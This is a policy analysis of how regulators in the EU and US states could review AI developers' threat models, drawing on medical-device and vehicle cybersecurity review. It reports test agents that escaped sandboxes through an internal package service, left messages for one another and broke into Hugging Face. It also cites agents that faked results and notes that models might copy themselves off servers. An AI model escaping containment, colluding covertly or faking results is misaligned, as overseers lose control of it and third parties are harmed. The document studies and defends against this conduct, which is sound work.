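The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55(1): evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

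The Code explains one way to meet these duties, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance by other means.

Under the Code's safety chapter, every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
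- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The signatory must also look for other risks, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios, models the pathways to harm using "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimates the probability and severity, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate". The Code lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided the number and detail are "appropriate", so a reviewer who finds only one cyberattack scenario would have to argue that one is too few.

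The company then defines risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the company decides in advance what to do if a later version reaches it. The safety margin must allow for weak testing, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people bypass.

The part of the Code on theft is closest to a conventional threat model because it describes the attacker. Signatories must protect a model against outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also consider insiders, including AI models, since a model might copy itself off the company's servers.

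### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, receives the framework and a Model Report for each model. The report contains the results of the risk modelling and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. The company compares the risks with and without safeguards, and supplies its test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. A reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

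The timing leaves little room for review before release. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, then give the AI Office access within five business days, so the Office might have the framework for only about a week before release. The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must justify the decision to release, but it need not include the documented risk modelling, so the public could have the model for three weeks before the regulator sees the analysis of how it might cause harm.

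After that, the company updates the report if something undermines its case for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

Under the Code, a company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept its threat model. The AI Office can object afterwards, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce those objections. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also require a company to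 reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. These are strong powers, but the Commission has to build a case before it can use them, whereas a vehicle authority can withhold approval until the carmaker supplies what is missing.

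### Models that nobody has released

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, which exposes a weakness in the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Read literally, it might not require a company to give the AI Office a threat model for a system it only uses internally, however dangerous the system is.

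*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this reading. The Code supports a broader one, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to stop development if the risk is unacceptable. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to companies or models that the Act leaves out. The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model is a version of one already on sale, because the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. That argument would be harder to apply to a new model that the company never meant to release. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so even a company that followed the Code might never send one for an unreleased model.

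### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later rounds of training, according to Huxiu. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessment when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which gives California some information about unreleased models that the EU might not get.

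Nobody in California can reject a threat model. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries but does not approve them. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to publish its framework, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own rules. A company that wrote a poor threat model but followed it would probably avoid a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but the act does not require the office to approve a threat model before release.

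Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. According to Huxiu, the law names development as well as deployment among its triggers, but the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The law covers earlier stages indirectly, through the audits and through assessments of the risks of internal use. It appears to rely on disclosure and audit rather than official approval, so an auditor could report that a company's threat model omits an obvious attack but probably could not stop the release.

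### What authorities have reviewed so far

The AI Office began asking for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, the day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, publicly confirmed them. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, including security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

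OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily disclosed documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

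Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by November and that the Commission was analyzing their answers. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and which models were responsible. Companies must report serious incidents, and the Code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Virkkunen said the reports received so far did not give a full picture and she had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

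One of the Commission's November questions was how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a company's threat model assumed that staff could follow an agent's reasoning and stop it in time, that assumption may need revising. The Commission has not announced that it has accepted or rejected any developer's risk modelling. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

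The AI Office also has few ways of checking what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should see internal-only models, monitoring systems and incident records, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

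## What an AI regulator could borrow, and what does not carry over

AI regulators have begun to receive threat models but have little experience judging them. Reviewers of medical devices and vehicles have more, and nine of their practices could help. Most would need changes, and a few depend on things that AI models lack.

### Deciding which models to review

A pump that can connect to the internet is a cyber device even if its maker never intended it to connect. The FDA also considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when judging how much security a device needs. An AI regulator could likewise require a full threat model for any AI model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, even if the developer sells it as a writing assistant.

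To decide which models their rules cover, the EU and California start with the amount of computing used in training. This is easy to measure, but as training methods improve, a fixed threshold will gradually miss some capable models. A test based on capability would be better but harder to apply. An inspector can see a USB port on a device, but a model's dangerous skill shows up only in tests, and a developer that tests half-heartedly may not find it.

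A regulator could use both triggers. A large training run would require the developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine how much the developer had to document. If the developer had not tested for a skill, the regulator would assume the model had it, as MITRE's rubric for medical devices assigns the worst value to an unknown answer. *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute on what AI oversight could learn from the FDA, recommends compulsory notification of large training runs.

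### The views a developer should supply

The FDA's architecture views have rough AI equivalents. A system view would show everything the model can reach, including tools, data, passwords and other services, both in the developer's laboratory and when customers use it. An update view would show who can change the model or its safeguards, and how quickly the company could withdraw a bad version. Separate use case views would cover a customer's conversation, a long unsupervised coding task, and a hacking test with the safeguards off.

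A mass-harm view, modeled on the FDA's multi-patient view, may be the most useful idea to borrow. All copies of a model are identical, so a trick that gets one copy past its safeguards will probably work on the rest. Agents can also pass on what they discover. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If they work independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets out, whereas a threat model that assessed one agent at a time would put the risk at 0.01%. More than two would rarely get out, but if the agents can leave notes for one another, a single discovery could release all 10,000.

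### Assuming that the isolation fails

The FDA recommends that device makers assume an attacker controls the hospital network. An AI developer could assume that the model will try to leave the environment it runs in, and that some users will try to get past its safeguards. The developer would then have to show what limits the harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes were meant to have no uncontrolled route to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal service that had internet access. The agents used this service to leave one another messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they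 broke into parts of Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

The assumption of isolation was false, much like the claim that a pump with a USB port is "air-gapped". A reviewer with a diagram of the test environment might have asked what an agent could do if it took over the package service. OpenAI could not have listed the flaws that the agents exploited, because nobody had known about them. Under a hostile default, it would have assumed that the service had some flaw, without needing to know which, and put another barrier behind it. OpenAI now recommends much the same approach, with several independent controls for each security objective and no single control treated as fully robust.

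"Assume the model is hostile" is too vague to review, so an AI regulator should specify what the model can do. The FDA's version specifies an attacker who can alter, drop or replay messages. An AI regulator might similarly tell developers to assume that an agent can read everything in its sandbox, use any password it finds, exchange messages with other agents and exploit one unknown flaw.

A developer that did all this might still fail to contain its agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. The developer should therefore also show how quickly its staff would notice an escape and how they would stop it.

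A developer with evidence could argue for a milder assumption. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That result could support a lower rating for the product on sale, but not for tests that run without those protections.

### A list of threats, and ratings that expire

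Annex 5 of Regulation 155 gives carmakers 67 examples of threats. The EU's Code of Practice names four broad risks and leaves the routes to each developer. An AI regulator could publish a list of routes, such as these:

- An agent uses a password that nobody gave it.
- Agents coordinate through a channel that the developer did not approve.
- A thief copies the model and removes its safeguards.
- A user splits a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless.

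A developer could argue that an entry does not apply, for instance because a model with no tools cannot log in to anything. The regulator could draw the entries from the 44 incidents METR has documented in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

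The list would go out of date faster than Annex 5, so the regulator should be able to add entries without new legislation. It would also be less complete. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, warns that identifying in advance everything that could go wrong with a base model may be intractable. The list can set a minimum, but a developer would also need to look for threats that are not on it.

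Ratings need more adaptation than the list does. Engineers rate an attack on a pump by how hard it is, but for a model that criminals might misuse, the useful measure is how much easier the model makes the attack. The developer should therefore rate each attack twice, once without the model's help and once with it. On the attack-potential scale that carmakers use, an attack that takes an expert up to six months scores 23 points if nothing else makes it harder, and its feasibility is low. If the model lets a merely proficient attacker finish within a month, the score falls to 7 and the feasibility is high. The estimates of time and skill would be as uncertain as they are for cars, but a reviewer could see what the developer was claiming.

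Each rating should also have an expiry condition. Jennifer Tang notes in *Rapid Reaction*, a set of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology, that tests before release may miss behavior that emerges when a model interacts with outside systems and tools. A developer might therefore write, "Low until we connect the model to a new kind of tool, and no later than 1 April 2027." Under the EU Code, companies already state what would invalidate their overall case for release. If each rating had its own condition, the reviewer would see which part of the case had failed.

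New tools appear so often that a carelessly worded condition could expire every week. The developer could instead tie the condition to a fixed test and repeat that test on a schedule. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes periodic retesting for AI medical devices because many of them behave unpredictably in ways that appear only after deployment.

### Telling developers what fails

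Italy's checklist for carmakers includes statements that, if true, fail the company. An AI regulator could publish its own:

- The developer calls a test environment isolated but does not list every connection to it.
- It tested for dangerous abilities only with the safeguards on.
- Nobody on duty has the authority to stop a test.
- New test results contradicted a risk rating, and the developer kept the rating without giving a reason.

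These statements concern evidence and procedure, which a regulator can judge now, while a passing score for "safe" would be hard to defend. Developers would tailor their submissions to the list, as carmakers can with Annex 5, so reviewers would still need to ask for the evidence behind some answers.

Some opponents of AI licensing also want published criteria. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that the US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models without any public standard for what made them dangerous. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports that the administration also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments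 of models. Without those assessments, developers have less chance to learn from one another's failures.

An AI regulator could use the FDA's format for writing up deficiencies with little change. Its reviewers can describe what the developer submitted, what is wrong with it, why that matters to the decision and what would resolve it, without any new law or science. Explaining why a fault matters will take more work than at the FDA, whose reviewers can often cite guidance or a recognized standard. AI has few settled standards, so reviewers would often have to explain what harm the fault could cause.

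### Checking the company as well as the model

Regulation 155 separates the audit of a carmaker's processes from the assessment of each vehicle. The July incident is a good argument for doing the same with AI. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff who investigated an alert linked it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders repaired the package service after finding that agents had taken control of it. But the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

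An auditor might find this kind of failure by asking how an engineer's warning reaches someone who can stop a test, but a document about the model would not show it.

A company audit would also save time by letting reviewers examine each of a developer's frequent releases more briefly. But reviewers should not rely on the audit as heavily as Italy's vehicle assessors do. A carmaker with sound processes usually builds the car it designed, but an AI developer's model can behave unexpectedly even when the developer's processes are equally sound.

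### Updating and reporting

The FDA encourages device makers to warn customers and plan a fix within 30 days of learning about a vulnerability with uncontrolled risk. A similar deadline for OpenAI to tell a regulator, starting from the first known escape to the internet on 26 May, would have expired on 25 June, 16 days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face. The regulator might not have acted on the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down that the isolation had failed, and the July tests depended on that isolation.

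Deciding what to report is the difficult part. Agents often probe their surroundings, and a regulator that asked for a report of every attempt would receive too many to review. It could instead ask for reports only when an agent reached something that the developer had listed as unreachable in its threat model. The FDA waives some reports for companies that fix a flaw quickly, but an AI regulator should probably not copy that, since it needs incident reports to improve its list of threats.

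After a serious incident, the regulator should also be able to decide what investigators examine. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June fell outside that period. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models and analyze their training data.

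AI regulators could borrow the FDA's approach to planned changes. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker of an AI medical device lists the modifications it expects to make and explains how it will validate them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. An AI developer could likewise get advance agreement for routine updates, but would have to revise its threat model if it added a new tool or weakened a safeguard.

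### A fictional threat model and the reply

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has signed the EU Code and sends the AI Office this threat model for cyber misuse:

> Criminals could use Larkfield 3 to break into company networks and steal data or demand a ransom. In our tests, the model completed 2 of 40 attacks on simulated networks, below our threshold for concern of 10. The model refuses requests for help with hacking, and our filters block most attempts to get around these refusals. We ran all tests in an isolated environment, so the model posed no risk to outsiders before release. We rate the remaining risk as low.

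The paragraph has an attacker, a harm, a test result and a threshold set in advance, so it is better than many first attempts would be. The trouble is in the annex, which says that the model made one attempt at each attack, lasting an hour, with its safeguards on. A reviewer could reply:

> You rate the risk of cyber misuse as low because Larkfield 3 completed 2 of 40 simulated attacks. Your annex shows that the model had one attempt of one hour at each attack, with its safeguards on. These results do not show what the model could do for criminals who made repeated attempts, took longer or bypassed the safeguards, so we cannot tell whether the model is below your threshold of 10 or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, your safety margin must allow for weak testing and bypassed safeguards. Please repeat the 40 attacks with the safeguards off, at least 50 attempts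 at each, and the tools that a customer could connect. Report how many attacks the model completed at least once, and the time and computing power you allowed. Alternatively, you may assume that the model has crossed the threshold and show that your safeguards are adequate for a model that capable.

The number of attempts matters because 2 successes out of 40 could mean two different things if each attack is tried only once. The model may always succeed against two weak networks and always fail against the rest. Or it may have a 5% chance against any of them, in which case 50 independent attempts at one network would produce at least one success about 92% of the time.

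The last sentence of the reply gives Larkfield the FDA's worst-case route, which spares it the tests if it would rather strengthen its safeguards.

The reviewer should send a second deficiency with this request, asking Larkfield to diagram every connection to its test environment and explain what would happen if an agent took over each one. The requested hacking tests would run with the safeguards off, as OpenAI's did in July, and Larkfield has described its test environment only as "isolated". Larkfield should answer the second deficiency before it repeats the tests. The reviewer could also raise a minor deficiency because Larkfield's rating has no expiry condition.

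### Where AI differs from a pump or a car

An engineer can trace a command through a pump from the server to the motor, but nobody can do the same inside a large AI model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. If the developer says it trained the model to refuse hacking requests, a reviewer has no separate refusal component to inspect. Traceability therefore stops at the model, and for what happens inside it the developer can offer only statistics, which are weaker evidence than they look. If testers try 1,000 times to get past the safeguards and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. With a million similar attempts by the public, that would mean up to 3,000 successes, and a new kind of trick might work far more often. The system view and the hostile default do carry over, because they concern the ordinary software around the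 model, which is where the agents got out in July.

Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. A pump's designers decide what it will do before they build it, so they can analyze the threats during design. An AI developer has to guess what its model will be able to do, then revise those guesses after testing and again when customers find new uses. A single approval at release therefore can't work well, and an "exhaustive" risk assessment isn't possible, so expiry conditions and duties to update become more important. A predetermined change plan helps with changes the developer makes on purpose, but not with an ability that nobody expected.

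The FDA clears most devices through the 510(k) process, which compares a new device with one already on sale, called a predicate. AI has no equivalent baseline, because developers build a new model to do things the old one could not, and in most cases no regulator ever found the old one safe. This rules out a 510(k) for AI. The loss is limited, because the comparison was already a poor guide to security when a new threat affected both devices. A regulator could look instead to premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices, which needs no predicate. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers general-purpose models at least as complex as those devices, and potentially as dangerous. None of the nine practices depends on a predicate, and a developer could still use its previous threat model to show which old assumptions no longer hold.

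Harm before sale is a more serious problem for both regimes. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review triggered by release, such as type approval or premarket review, would not have covered it. A regulator can still apply company audits, incident reports and the hostile default to a laboratory. Device law also has a precedent for acting earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the FDA has approval gates before a company tests a product on people as well as before it sells one. An AI regulator could require permission for the riskiest experiments, such as hacking tests with the safeguards off, but not for ordinary research.

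Reviewers are also scarce, because a regulator has to compete with AI companies for the few people who understand the newest models. The best evidence is also inside those companies. Practices that rely on the reviewer to notice what is missing will therefore work less well, including letting developers choose their method and using broad words such as "appropriate". Fixed views, a minimum list and published failing statements are less affected, because a competent generalist can apply them. The hostile default helps too, because it puts the burden of proof about controls on the developer rather than the reviewer.

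More money would narrow the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI regulators to have funding comparable to that of other safety regulators, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million. It suggests that large developers could pay part of the cost. The AI Now Institute warns that this kind of funding could give the industry leverage over its regulator, citing the FDA, which must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees.

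### Who wants approval for AI, and who doesn't

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on those experiments. A regulator could adopt almost all of the nine practices without the license, which is what the public argument is mostly about.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is the clearest supporter of pre-market approval, which it called for in 2023 for foundation models. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and wanted AI brought into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their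 release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes the institute's complaint that Britain's AI Security Institute has excellent testers but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general models underlying them. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. But it also considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because that is when a company has the most reason to comply.

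The White House briefly supported the idea. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that new models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Five days later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the plan to screen models and argued that voluntary oversight led by developers was no longer enough, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). But the order President Trump signed on 2 June sets up a largely voluntary scheme and expressly creates no mandatory license, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The president of the Future of Life Institute called the order a step in the right direction but insufficient, in *FLI President on White House Executive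 Order* (2026).

Opponents of approval make different arguments. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security and considerably harm innovation and competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI produces speech, so requiring approval could violate the US Constitution, and questions what "proven safe" would mean. Londoño also opposes approval, but considers the present arrangement worse in some ways because a formal regime would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

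Delay is the objection with the most evidence. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and only 8% in the United States. The figures don't show how many companies had applied to the FDA, or whether the European devices worked well. But an AI model without a predicate would resemble a De Novo device. A De Novo decision typically takes about a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. A review limited to the threat model could be much faster, as Italy's cybersecurity assessments of cars are, though a short deadline leaves assessors little time to read.

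Some critics think a single checkpoint is the wrong design, however fast it is. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026), from the US research institute Data & Society, calls for oversight throughout development and deployment instead of a single laboratory test.

Independent auditors are the main alternative. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Illinois will require auditors with proven competence in the safety of advanced models from 2028, and that developers there must publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Connecticut will try out up to five "independent verification organizations". Auditors could relieve the shortage of government experts, but they would draw on the same small pool of people, and they have a reason to be lenient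 if their clients can replace them. Europe's vehicle authorities reduce that problem by making the decision themselves when a private technical service does the testing.

Others would have the developer write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. The format suits AI because the developer can choose its evidence and revise the argument when a model behaves unexpectedly. But it also helps a company that wants to persuade its readers, who may not notice an attack that the argument never mentions. It would be sensible to require that a safety case include a threat model, reviewed against a minimum list.

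Audits and safety cases do not determine what happens when a review finds a problem. Carmakers know that a vehicle authority can refuse approval. An auditor can record that Larkfield's test environment is connected to the internet, but someone needs the power to stop the test.
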